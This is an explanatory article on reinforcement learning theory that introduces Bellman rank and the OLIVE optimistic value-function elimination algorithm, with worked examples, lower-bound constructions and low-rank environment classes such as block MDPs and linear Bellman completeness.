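# Bellman rank and optimistic value-function elimination in reinforcement learning

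## The exploration problem in environments too large to visit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment step by step, collects rewards, and tries to find a way of acting that collects more, without being told which actions were right. What it observes depends on what it tries, and deciding what to try in order to learn is called the exploration problem. One solution is optimistic value-function elimination. The agent starts with a list of candidate functions that predict future reward, follows the candidate that predicts the most, and eliminates every candidate that the resulting data contradict. Bellman rank is a number that limits how many rounds this takes. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced both ideas for environments with more situations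 than any agent could visit. In the worst case, exploring such environments can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### States, policies and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. One run of the task, called an episode, lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the agent picks one of K actions, receives a reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. Jiang and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, as does Li (2025) in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*.

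For example, a commuter has two decisions to make, so H = 2. From home she walks to either the bus stop or the railway station, and once there she either waits or takes a taxi. The reward is 1 for arriving at work on time and 0 for arriving late. A taxi always gets her there on time, but the fare reduces her reward by 0.4, to 0.6. At the bus stop, a bus is in sight half the time. Waiting there gets her to work on time with probability 0.9 if a bus is in sight and 0.2 if not. The train is on time with probability 0.7.

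We can solve this backwards, starting with the choice at the bus stop. She should wait if a bus is in sight (0.9 against 0.6) and take the taxi if none is (0.6 against 0.2). Walking to the bus stop is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, provided she acts well there. Walking to the station is worth 0.7, so she should go to the bus stop.

The numbers 0.75 and 0.7 are values of the optimal value function, or Q-function, which gives the total future reward of taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. The backward calculation is the Bellman equation:

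Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = E[ rₕ + max over a′ of Q⋆ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the random next state, and the value after the last step is zero. Always taking the action with the highest Q⋆ value is optimal. This rule is the greedy policy of Q⋆. Every other candidate function also has a greedy policy, which need not be optimal.

A newcomer to the city does not have these probabilities and must learn them by travelling. How well she learns is usually measured by sample complexity or regret. Sample complexity is the number of episodes that is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. An algorithm with such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Regret is the total reward lost over all episodes played, compared with using the best policy from the start. An algorithm that plays terrible policies throughout learning and then returns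 an excellent one can have low sample complexity but large regret. If regret is small relative to the number of episodes, most of the policies played were good, and one picked from them at random will usually be good enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a stricter criterion, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes whose policy is more than ε worse than the best, for every ε at once, and so implies a regret bound.

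For small environments this problem is largely solved. With S states and a reward of up to 1 per step, Steier gives the necessary and sufficient number of episodes as roughly S·K·H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The agent visits every state often enough, records what it observes in a table, and calculates values from the table.

### Why a camera defeats the table

An agent that perceives the world through a camera cannot keep such a table. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10 to the power 17,000 different values. A robot that returns to the same spot in a kitchen receives a slightly different image because the light has changed or someone has moved a cup. If each image counts as a state, the agent never sees the same state twice, so it never has two observations of a state to average, and a bound proportional to S is useless. Li's impossibility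 proofs rely on this lack of repeated states in large state spaces.

So the agent has to generalise from the images it has seen to those it has not. The designer gives it a function class, a set of N candidate value functions (all the settings of some neural network, say), from which it must find a good one. When the same sample can be used to check every candidate, the number of observations needed grows with log N rather than N. Suppose checking each candidate means estimating the average of some quantity between 0 and 1. By a standard inequality, ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) observations are enough to get all N averages right to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a million candidates need about 875 observations and a trillion need about 1,570.

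Most classes used in practice are infinite, so the covering number replaces N. It is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) measures that accuracy by the largest gap between two functions at any step, state and action. If a function has d adjustable weights, a grid with spacing ρ along each weight has about (1/ρ)^d points, so the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly like d·log(1/ρ), in proportion to the number of weights.

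Two assumptions about the class recur throughout the theory. Realizability means that the class contains the true Q⋆. Completeness is a stronger assumption, which requires that applying one step of the Bellman equation to any candidate give another function in the class. Suppose the commuter's class contains Q⋆ and an overoptimistic candidate that assigns a value of 1 to waiting at the bus stop, whether or not a bus is in sight. Applying one step of the Bellman equation to this candidate gives walking to the bus stop a value of 1. If no function in the class assigns that value at the first step, the class is realizable but not complete.

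Algorithms that imitate the backward calculation by regression fit each step's function to the reward plus the fitted value of the next step. They need completeness because errors accumulate from step to step if the target function is outside the class. But completeness is an awkward assumption. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) describes it as a property of the environment and the class together, so it cannot be checked from the class alone. Li adds that it is not monotone, because adding a single function to a complete class may destroy completeness, whereas enlarging a class can never destroy realizability. OLIVE, the elimination algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, does not require completeness.

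### Contextual decision processes

The Markov property is also doubtful when the agent sees only images, since one image rarely contains everything that matters for the future. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a more general model, the contextual decision process, which has a set of contexts, K actions, a horizon H and a rule for the environment's behavior. The rule specifies the distribution of the first context x₁ and, for any history x₁, a₁, r₁, …, xₕ, aₕ, the joint distribution of the reward rₕ and the next context xₕ₊₁. Rewards and contexts can therefore depend on the whole history, but a policy depends only on the current context. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to at most 1 in an episode.

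An ordinary Markov decision process fits this framework when the context is the state together with the step number, which is included because the right action can depend on how much time remains. In a partially observable problem, the rewards and transitions depend on a hidden state, and the agent receives only an observation. Here the context can be the full record of observations, actions and rewards so far. This loses no achievable reward, because some policy based on such records is as good as any other policy, but it makes the set of contexts enormous. A shorter record is often enough. In Atari video games, researchers commonly use the last four frames, since a few frames can show which way a ball is moving.

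The model is too general to guarantee that learning is feasible, because it includes every Markov decision process and every partially observable problem of any size, and some of those would take an infeasible amount of data to learn.

### A lock with a billion combinations

In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) used a kind of combination lock to show how hopeless exploration can be. Each step has a good hidden state and a bad one. In the good state, one of the K actions leads to the next good state, and all the others lead to the bad one, from which the agent can never return to a good state. Both states produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell whether it has gone wrong. The only reward comes at the last step, and it is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if every action in the episode was right, and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

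The agent's observations along the way carry no information. In each episode, it effectively chooses one of K^H action sequences and flips that sequence's coin once, so the task is the same as finding the best arm of a slot machine with K^H arms. For n arms, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that any method fails with probability at least 1/3 on some instance unless it makes at least n/(72ε²) pulls. The lock therefore requires on the order of K^H/ε² episodes.

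With two actions and thirty steps, there are 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 action sequences. For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 billion episodes, or 47 years at one episode per second. The bound is large mainly because there are so many sequences, not because rewards are noisy. Even if the right sequence always gave a reward of 1 and all others gave 0, an agent would need over 500 million attempts on average to find it.

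Exploration can be hard even when no states are hidden. In the version that Jiang and colleagues give, the environment is a tree in which every action leads down a new branch. The agent sees exactly which node it has reached, and one leaf among K^H has a slightly higher expected reward than the rest. This is a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions, but it has over a billion states, while the original lock has only 60. If the agent could see those 60 states, it could map all 120 combinations of state and action in at most 120 episodes and would then only have to compare a handful of final coins. Exploration becomes hard when the agent has neither a small set of states nor any other regularity to exploit.

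A realizable function class, meaning one that contains the true Q⋆, does not by itself supply the regularity. The tree has such a class, with one candidate function for each leaf q that predicts 1/2 + ε on the path to q and 1/2 everywhere else. The class has N = 2^30 members, but the natural logarithm of N is only about 21, so by the formula above about 1,200 observations would be enough to identify Q⋆ if each observation could test every candidate. Jiang and colleagues give the contextual bandit, the special case H = 1, as a setting where K·log(N)/ε² episodes are enough.

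In the tree, no single sample can test all the candidates. An episode that ends at leaf q tests only the candidate for q, which predicts a better coin there, while all the other candidates predict a fair coin. To test another candidate, the agent must go to another leaf, so it needs N separate tests. Unlike in supervised learning, where the examples come from a fixed source whatever the learner believes, the agent's own policy determines which data it collects. A policy that never reaches the informative leaf never produces evidence about it. Acting at random does not solve this, because a random agent reaches any given leaf on average once in 2^30 episodes.

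Assuming completeness would not help the agent either, because the tree's class is already complete and learning still takes a billion episodes. Applying one step of the Bellman equation to the candidate for leaf q gives 1/2 + ε on the path to q and 1/2 elsewhere, which is the same candidate one step earlier. At the last step it gives the true expected reward, which is also in the class. For further bad cases under realizability alone, *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) cites exponential lower bounds by Weisz and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

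Li states the general result that, in the worst case, the number of episodes needed is at least on the order of 1/ε² times the smallest of three quantities: K^H, the number of policies under consideration, and the number of states times K. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. Crude methods nearly match the bound. The agent can play at random and reuse the episodes that agree with each policy, try the policies one by one, or fill in a table of values for every state and action. In the tree with K = 2 and H = 30, each of these methods takes a billion episodes or more.

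### What deterministic transitions made possible

The same 2016 paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues also has a positive result, the immediate forerunner of OLIVE. It assumes at most M hidden states per step, realizability, and optimal values that depend only on the current observation. The last assumption rules out the lock, whose good and bad states look alike. The result also assumes deterministic hidden transitions, so the agent can return to a hidden state by replaying the same actions. The agent can skip any state where all surviving candidates already predict the same average value, and it trains in at most M·H hidden states during a full search. It needs about M·K²·H⁶/ε³ episodes, times log N and smaller logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of distinct images. With random transitions, replaying the same actions may not lead back to the same state, and the paper left that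 case open.

Real environments are seldom deterministic, and few are as hard to explore as the lock. When a robot learns that a candidate function is wrong about one corner of the kitchen, it usually also learns something about many other candidates and many other routes to that corner. Jiang and colleagues introduced Bellman rank to measure this overlap. The aim is to identify what an environment and a function class must have in common, short of determinism, for data from a few policies to test all the candidates at once.

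## The elimination algorithm, step by step

OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination) can test a candidate value function without knowing the correct one. By the Bellman equation, a correct value function's prediction at one step equals, on average, the reward plus its prediction at the next. If the two sides differ, the candidate is wrong somewhere, and OLIVE can detect the difference by running ordinary episodes.

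### The average Bellman error

Jiang and colleagues call the mean difference between the two sides the average Bellman error. For a candidate f, a roll-in policy π and a step h, it is

ℰ(f, π, h) = E[ f(xₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(xₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ]

The roll-in policy π picks the actions at steps 1 to h − 1 and so determines which contexts the agent reaches at step h. The greedy policy of f, π_f, picks the actions at steps h and h + 1. After the last step, every candidate predicts zero.

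The commuter's overoptimistic candidate always assigns a value of 1 to waiting at the bus stop. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to taking a taxi from there. Its greedy policy then always waits at the bus stop, which earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on average. If the roll-in policy walks to the bus stop, the candidate's average Bellman error at step 2 is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If the roll-in policy walks to the station instead, the error depends only on the candidate's predictions there, and it is zero if the candidate assigns 0.7 to waiting for the train.

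Because the error is an average, positive and negative parts can cancel. Suppose another candidate always takes the taxi from the bus stop, and values the taxi at 0.7 when a bus is in sight and at 0.5 when none is. The taxi is worth 0.6 in both cases, so the errors are 0.1 and −0.1. A bus is in sight half the time however she reaches the stop, so the errors average to zero under every roll-in policy, and none can detect them. The mistake does little harm, though, because the candidate's average prediction over her arrivals is 0.6, which is what its own policy earns from there.

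Squaring the differences before averaging would prevent the cancellation, and many earlier methods define the error that way, but it also counts randomness as error. For example, *Q*⋆ correctly values waiting at 0.9 when a bus is in sight, because the reward is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.81, and their weighted average is 0.09 instead of zero. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this bias as a variance term and notes a known remedy, which is to draw two independent next states from the same state. That requires a simulator or some way of going back a step, which an agent in the real world usually lacks. The plain average has no such bias, so OLIVE can estimate it from ordinary episodes, without a second draw.

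### Valid functions

Jiang and colleagues call a candidate valid if its average Bellman error is zero at every step under the greedy policy of every candidate in the class. The average Bellman error is a sum of the errors in single states, each weighted by the probability that the roll-in policy visits that state. In a Markov decision process, Q⋆ has zero error in every state, so it is always valid.

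However, a valid function may be far from Q⋆. The test involves only the candidate's own greedy actions at steps h and h + 1, so a function can pass by correctly predicting the return of its own greedy policy, even if that policy is poor.

OLIVE uses only a candidate's greedy policy and the value the candidate assigns to the greedy action in each context. The designer can therefore supply a list of policies and a separate list of functions that assign one value to each context, and treat every pair as a candidate. A thousand policies and a thousand such functions make a million pairs, but log N is only twice what it would be for a thousand candidates.

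OLIVE searches for the valid candidate whose policy has the highest expected return. If the class contains Q⋆, that policy is optimal. If it does not, OLIVE can still find a policy nearly as good as the best valid candidate's, provided a valid candidate exists, so it needs a weaker assumption than realizability. The guarantee is also weaker, because the best valid candidate's policy may be much worse than the optimal one.

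### The procedure

A tutorial by Krishnamurthy and Sun (2021), *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, reduces OLIVE to four short steps. The full algorithm, which has to allow for sampling error, runs as follows:

1. The agent collects n_est episodes, acting in any way at all, and keeps only the first context of each. For every candidate, it averages the value of the greedy action over these contexts. This is the candidate's predicted start value.
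2. Among the surviving candidates, it picks the one with the highest predicted start value. Call this candidate fₜ and its greedy policy πₜ.
3. It follows πₜ for n_eval episodes and estimates the average Bellman error of fₜ at each of the H steps.
4. It adds up the H errors. If the sum is at most 5ε/8, it returns πₜ and stops.
5. If not, it picks a step hₜ at which the estimated error is at least 5ε/(8H). There must be one, since otherwise the sum would be below 5ε/8.
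6. It collects n further episodes. In these it follows πₜ at every step except hₜ, where it picks one of the K actions uniformly at random.
7. From these episodes it estimates the error of every surviving candidate at step hₜ. It discards each one whose error is larger than a threshold φ in absolute value, and goes back to item 2.

In item 4, the agent compares the prediction with the result. When it adds the errors of fₜ over an episode, the intermediate predictions cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the prediction at the start minus the total reward, which measures how far πₜ fell short of what fₜ predicted.

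The fractions of ε are chosen to keep the total loss within ε. Jiang and colleagues make the first two batches large enough that every predicted start value and the sum in item 4 are within ε/8 of their true averages. Suppose the best valid candidate survives. Because the agent preferred fₜ, the true average prediction of fₜ is at most ε/4 lower than that of the best valid candidate. If the agent then stops, πₜ earns at most 5ε/8 + ε/8 = 3ε/4 less than fₜ predicts, and therefore at most ε less than the best valid candidate predicts.

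The threshold is φ = ε/(12H√M), where M is the Bellman rank, and n is large enough that every estimate in item 7 is within φ of the true error. A valid candidate has a true error of zero, so its estimate is within φ of zero and it survives. The candidate the agent has just followed is eliminated. Its estimated error at step hₜ was at least 5ε/(8H), so its true error there is at least ε/(2H), which is 6√M times φ. Unrepresentative data can make these guarantees fail, but the batch sizes keep the probability of that below δ over the whole run.

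The batch sizes, with natural logarithms, are:

- n_est = (32/ε²) · ln(6N/δ)
- n_eval = (288H²/ε²) · ln(12H²M·L/δ)
- n = (4608H²MK/ε²) · ln(12NHM·L/δ)

Here L = ln(6H√M·ζ/ε), where ζ bounds the size of certain vectors in the definition of Bellman rank. The formula for n_eval does not contain N because the agent chooses fₜ before collecting that batch and uses the batch to test only fₜ. The other two batches must give accurate estimates for all N candidates at once, so their sizes include a factor of log N.

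Later presentations change some details. *Bellman Rank*, a University of Washington lecture by Jamieson, tests candidates at every step of the episode instead of one chosen step. A candidate stays eligible while the sum of its squared estimated errors over all earlier rounds is below a fixed limit. The agent plays a fixed number of rounds and then returns the policy from the round in which the prediction was closest to the result.

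### One batch tests every candidate

In each round, the agent runs only one candidate's policy, πₜ. The distribution of contexts at step hₜ depends only on πₜ, so the agent can collect a dataset once and then evaluate any candidate on it without acting again (Brantley and Kakade, *Bellman Rank*, Harvard lecture slides). Within a round, the task is therefore the same as in supervised learning.

The action at step hₜ complicates this. The average Bellman error of f requires the action that π_f would take there, and different candidates take different actions. If the agent kept following πₜ at that step, its data would be useless for testing a candidate that prefers another action. The uniformly random action gives every candidate some relevant episodes. The agent then estimates the error of f as

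(1/n) · Σᵢ K · 1[aₕ = π_f(xₕ)] · ( f(xₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(xₕ₊₁, π_f(xₕ₊₁)) )

The sum runs over the n episodes, and h stands for hₜ. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the random action in that episode is the one π_f would take, and 0 otherwise. A match occurs with probability 1/K, so multiplying by K makes the estimate correct on average. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

For example, suppose the commuter walks to the bus stop on 1,000 days and tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to wait or take a taxi. She waits on about 500 days and can use them to test every candidate whose greedy policy always waits. She can use the other days to test every candidate whose greedy policy always takes the taxi. For a candidate that waits only when a bus is in sight, she uses about 250 days of each kind. In every case, she adds up the differences from the matching days, doubles the total,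 and divides by 1,000.

Only one of the agent's actions has to match the candidate's. The formula also contains the candidate's action at the next step, but the agent only looks up the value f assigns to that action and does not have to take it. If the agent acted at random throughout, all H actions would have to match, which would happen in one episode in K^H instead of one in K.

Choosing the action at random increases the number of episodes needed, because each candidate's test uses only about 1/K of the batch. Weighting by K makes individual terms up to K times as large, but most terms are zero, so the variance grows only in proportion to K. For a finite class, Jiang and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance, so n contains a factor of K. A bound based only on the terms' maximum size would give K² instead.

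Another version of the test avoids the random action by using the Q-type error. In this version, the roll-in policy also picks the action at the tested step, so the agent can use its episodes as they are. The error defined above, in which the candidate picks that action, is the V-type. Jamieson notes that the number of actions enters the bound only for the V-type. The two errors are identical when a candidate is tested on its own policy, as in item 3 of the procedure.

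### A worked example with four candidates

Consider a task with two steps and two actions. At the first step, action L leads to state A and action R leads to state B, with no reward. At the second step, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 in A or 0.6 in B, whichever action it takes. The best policy takes R first and earns 0.6.

The function class has four candidates. Each assigns one value to A and one to B:

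- f₁: 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B
- f₂: 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B
- f₃: 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B
- f₄: 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B

All four functions are self-consistent at step 1, meaning that each assigns L the same value as A and R the same value as B. Their errors at that step are zero under every roll-in, so only their errors at step 2 can distinguish them. The correct function, Q⋆, is f₁.

Jiang and colleagues arrange the errors in a table whose rows are roll-in policies and whose columns are candidates. For step 2 of this task, it looks like this:

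| Roll-in policy | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy of f₁ (reaches B) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Greedy policy of f₂ (reaches A) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Greedy policy of f₃ (reaches B) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Greedy policy of f₄ (reaches A) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each entry is the candidate's predicted value for the state reached, minus the reward there. In the second row, for example, f₂ predicts 0.9 in A and the reward is 0.3, so the entry for f₂ is 0.6. The column for f₁ is all zeros because f₁ is Q⋆. The agent doesn't know the table at first and learns one row from each batch.

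Suppose there are no sampling errors and ε = 0.1. The agent then stops when the sum of errors is at most 0.0625. The table has rank 2, so φ = 0.1/(12 × 2 × √2), or about 0.003.

**Round 1.** The predicted start values are 0.6 for f₁, 0.9 for f₂, 0.8 for f₃ and 0.7 for f₄. The agent follows f₂, goes left and receives 0.3. The shortfall of 0.6 is all at step 2, so the agent tests every candidate there. These tests give the second row of the table, and the agent discards f₂ and f₄ because both overrate A. It never followed f₄, but the data from A are enough to rule it out. The agent would also have discarded another thousand candidates in this round if they had wrong values for A. f₃ survives because it is right about A and the agent has not yet visited B.

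In **round 2**, the agent follows f₃ because it predicts a higher value than f₁, the other survivor. The agent goes right and receives 0.6 instead of the predicted 0.8. The third row of the table gives f₃ an error of 0.2, so the agent discards it. The error of f₁ is again zero.

**Round 3.** Only f₁ is left. It predicts 0.6, its policy earns 0.6, and the agent returns that policy.

With exact values, one episode per batch would have been enough, since nothing in this task is random. The general formula does not account for this, and with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 2√2 it sets n at about 74 million episodes for each round of elimination. Its constants are chosen to make a proof hold for any environment with the given H, K and M, so they are not a practical guide to choosing n.

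### Why the agent has to be optimistic

It may seem that the agent could follow any surviving candidate and stop as soon as one proves accurate. Jiang and colleagues give a simple example in which this fails. In every context, one action always pays 0 and the other always pays 1. Suppose the class contains Q⋆ and a candidate that predicts zero for both actions everywhere and breaks ties in favour of the worthless one. (With a single step per episode, the total reward stays within the usual limit of 1.)

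The zero candidate is valid. Its policy takes the worthless action and receives 0, as the candidate predicts. The result is the same under every other roll-in, because the V-type test always uses the candidate's own action at the tested step. No amount of data will eliminate the zero candidate, and an agent that followed it first would stop with a policy worth 0 when the best is worth 1. An optimistic agent follows Q⋆ instead, because Q⋆ predicts 1, so it doesn't need to eliminate the zero candidate.

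The Q-type error reveals the mistake only in data from a policy that takes the rewarding action. In that data, the zero candidate predicts 0 and the agent receives 1, so the error is −1. An agent that follows only the zero candidate never collects such data.

Something similar can happen with an invalid candidate. Add to the four-candidate task a fifth, which correctly values A at 0.3 but values B at only 0.2. Its policy goes left and earns the predicted 0.3. The candidate's value for B is far too low, but its policy never goes there, so the error never shows up in its own episodes. An agent that followed this candidate first and stopped because the prediction was correct would earn only half the available reward. OLIVE keeps the candidate in round 1 but eliminates it in round 2, when the agent follows f₃ to B and the fifth candidate has an error of −0.4.

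Without optimism, an agent that kept searching after finding a valid candidate could still take too long to find the best one. Suppose the class pairs each of a million policies with its true value. All million candidates are valid, so elimination removes none of them, and an agent that tried them in arbitrary order could need a million rounds to find the best. The optimistic agent picks it in the first round. Jiang and colleagues warn that without optimism, trying valid but inferior candidates could make the number of episodes exponential.

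Optimism works because the agent can test excessive predictions by acting on them. If fₜ predicts too much reward, the agent goes where the reward is supposed to be, does not find it, and eliminates fₜ. The agent has no reason to test a prediction that is too low. With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot collect the episodes that would refute an excessive prediction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also keeps the functions that fit the data, but uses them pessimistically, to calculate a lower bound on the value of each policy.

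In every round, an agent that can explore either finds that the prediction holds and the policy is good enough, or eliminates at least the candidate it followed. Brantley and Kakade conclude that the loop ends after at most N rounds, but this bound is of little use when N is in the billions. In the tree with 2^30 leaves from the previous section, a round at an ordinary leaf eliminates only two candidates, the one the agent followed and the one for the neighbouring leaf, which the random last action reaches half the time, so finding the good leaf could take about half a billion rounds.

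## Bellman rank and the environments where it is small

The bound of N rounds is for the worst case, in which each batch of data can rule out only the candidate the agent followed. Usually a batch can rule out many others too, because different policies often lead to the same states, and Bellman rank measures this overlap.

### The Bellman error matrix

For each step h, the average Bellman errors form a matrix like the four-candidate table in the previous section. It has a row for each candidate g's greedy policy π_g and a column for each candidate f being tested, and the entry in row π_g and column f is ℰ(f, π_g, h).

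The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of these H matrices. A matrix has rank at most M if every row is a weighted sum of the same M rows. A candidate with zero error in those M rows therefore has zero error in all N rows. For example, the four-candidate table has rank 2 because every roll-in policy leads to either A or B.

The same condition can be written as a factorisation:

ℰ(f, π_g, h) = ⟨νₕ(g), ξₕ(f)⟩

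Here νₕ(g) and ξₕ(f) are vectors of M numbers, and the brackets denote their inner product. νₕ(g) depends only on the roll-in policy, and ξₕ(f) depends only on the candidate. With a million candidates, the matrix has a trillion entries, but if M = 10, the vectors that determine them contain only 20 million numbers.

The formal definition also requires the length of νₕ(g) times the length of ξₕ(f) to be at most ζ, the norm parameter in OLIVE's batch sizes. This limit matters because the agent can only estimate the errors. If the vectors could be arbitrarily long, a candidate whose errors were too small to detect in all earlier rounds could still have a large error in the next one. In most of the environments below, ζ is small, and the bounds contain only its logarithm.

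The agent never calculates these vectors. OLIVE uses M and ζ to set its threshold and batch sizes, but as Brantley and Kakade point out, the vectors themselves only have to exist. The designer can therefore run the same algorithm without knowing what makes the rank small.

Bellman rank depends on both the environment and the function class. Each function in the class supplies a column of the Bellman error matrix, and its greedy policy supplies a row. In any Markov decision process, a class that contains only Q⋆ has rank zero. Adding a function adds a row and a column, so it can raise the rank but never lower it. In some environments the rank is small for every function class, while in others it is small only for classes of a particular form.

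### From states to hidden factors

In an environment with finitely many states, the factorisation follows from the definition of an average. Let νₕ(g) be the vector of probabilities that π_g reaches each state at step h, and let ξₕ(f) be the vector of mean errors of f in each state when f's greedy policy acts there. Their inner product is the average Bellman error, so the rank is at most the number of states.

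At step 2 the commuter is in one of three states: at the bus stop with a bus in sight, at the bus stop without one, or at the station. If the roll-in policy walks to the bus stop, the probabilities of these states are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The overoptimistic candidate, which values waiting at 1, has an error of 0.1 in the first state and 0.8 in the second. Suppose it is right about the train, so its error at the station is 0. The inner product of the probabilities and the errors is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.45, as before.

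The entries of νₕ(g) are probabilities that add up to 1, so its length is at most 1. Each entry of ξₕ(f) is at most 2 in absolute value, so its length is at most 2√M. Jiang and colleagues therefore set the norm parameter to ζ = 2√M.

The commuter's task has three states at step 2, but its rank there is at most 2. A bus is in sight half the time when she reaches the bus stop, whichever policy took her there, so the two bus-stop states are always equally likely. Two entries are therefore enough, one for the bus stop and one for the station. For the overoptimistic candidate, these entries are 0.45 and 0.

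The general form of this example is an environment with low-rank transitions, where

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₘ p(m | s, a) · q(s′ | m)

The current state and action determine the probabilities of M hidden factors, and the factor m alone determines the distribution q(· | m) of the next state. The roll-in policy affects the state at step h only by changing how often each factor occurs. So νₕ(g) contains the probabilities of the M factors under π_g, and entry m of ξₕ(f) is the mean error of f over states drawn from q(· | m). The rank is at most M for every function class, even with infinitely many states. OLIVE was the first sample-efficient algorithm for this setting.

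Jamieson gives a version in which the transition probability is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, φ⋆(s, a) and μ⋆(s′), whose entries need not be probabilities. The Bellman rank is then at most d, even if the designer does not know φ⋆.

### A grid world seen as pixels

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 100 cells and sees only a camera image, which varies with the light and random noise. Jiang and colleagues mention grid worlds with raw pixels as a popular experimental setting.

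The robot's route affects the probability that it is in a given cell, but once it is there, the image it sees does not depend on the route. Suppose a candidate overrates one corner cell by 0.3 in bright images and underrates it by 0.1 in dark ones, and half the images are bright. Its mean error in that cell is 0.1, whichever route the robot took. One number per cell therefore captures everything we can learn about a candidate from the test at step h, so the rank is at most 100, regardless of the number of possible images.

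It matters that the robot cannot influence the light. If it could switch on a lamp in one room and see the effect later, two routes to the same cell could produce different images. The hidden state would then have to include whether the lamp is on, which gives 200 combinations of cell and lamp setting, so the rank would be at most 200.

Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Algorithms for nonlinear function approximation*, calls an environment of this kind a block MDP if each image can come from only one hidden state. For any function class, the Bellman rank is at most the number of hidden states. Even when the rank is small, the agent still has to learn which images show which cell, and the function class has to make that possible. Krishnamurthy builds such a class from a set of decoders, functions that assign a hidden state to each image. Every candidate combines one decoder with a table of values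 for the hidden states and actions. The class contains Q⋆ if one of the decoders is correct. Its statistical complexity, which replaces log N, is roughly the number of table entries plus the logarithm of the number of decoders. With 100 cells, four actions and a million decoders, this is about 400 + 14.

The bound also holds if several hidden states can produce the same image, provided the candidates are reactive, that is, they depend only on the current observation and the step. The current observation and the candidate's subsequent actions are then again independent of the earlier route, given the hidden state.

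### Linear Bellman completeness

The rank can also be small because of the form of the candidates. Suppose the designer describes each state and action by d known features φ(s, a), and each candidate is a weighted sum of them, Qₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · wₕ. Linear Bellman completeness means that applying one step of the Bellman equation to such a function gives another weighted sum of the same features:

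r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of φ(s′, a′) · wₕ₊₁ ] = φ(s, a) · Tₕ(wₕ₊₁)

Here Tₕ(wₕ₊₁) is the new list of weights. Subtracting the right-hand side from the candidate's prediction gives its mean error for a particular state and action, φ(s, a) · (wₕ − Tₕ(wₕ₊₁)). If the roll-in policy π_g picks all the actions up to and including step h, the average error is

⟨ E[φ(sₕ, aₕ)], wₕ − Tₕ(wₕ₊₁) ⟩

The first vector is the average feature vector under π_g, and the second depends only on the candidate. Both have d entries, so the rank is at most d, however many states and actions there are. For exploration without rewards, *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (2022) gives a norm parameter of 4(H − h − 1)√d, with steps numbered from 0.

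Krishnamurthy uses block MDPs and linear completeness to illustrate two separate reasons for a low Bellman rank. In a block MDP, the dynamics have a bottleneck because a policy can affect the future only through a few hidden states. Under linear completeness, the dynamics need no bottleneck because the Bellman errors of the candidate value functions are linear functions.

### Q-type and V-type

The derivation for linear completeness uses the Q-type error, in which the roll-in policy picks the action at the tested step. The original OLIVE uses the V-type error, in which the candidate picks that action. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the V-type gets its name because it depends only on the value a candidate gives to its own greedy action in each state, while the Q-type depends on the full Q-function.

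Under linear completeness, the factorisation no longer holds after switching to the V-type, because the average feature vector then depends on both the roll-in policy, which determines the states, and the candidate, which determines the actions. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) therefore lists the model as one without a low Bellman rank.

An example shows how far apart the two ranks can be. The agent's first action takes it to one of N rooms, evenly spaced around a circle. In every room, a safe action gives reward 1 and a risky action gives reward 0. Candidate j correctly values the safe action at 1 everywhere, but values the risky action in room i at (1 + cos θᵢⱼ)/2, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between rooms i and j. This is 1 in room j and less than 1 elsewhere. Candidate j therefore assigns every room a value of 1, and its greedy policy breaks ties by going to room j and taking the risky action there.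 Together with Q⋆, these candidates form a complete class, and all of them are linear in four features.

- In the V-type matrix, candidate j has an error of 1 in room j, where it takes the risky action and receives nothing. Its error is 0 in every other room, where it takes the safe action. The matrix for the N candidates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is N.
- In the Q-type matrix, roll-in policy i takes the risky action in room i, and the error of candidate j is (1 + cos θᵢⱼ)/2. The cosine of a difference between two angles is cos α cos β + sin α sin β, so three numbers per policy and three per candidate are enough. The rank is at most 3, even with a million rooms.

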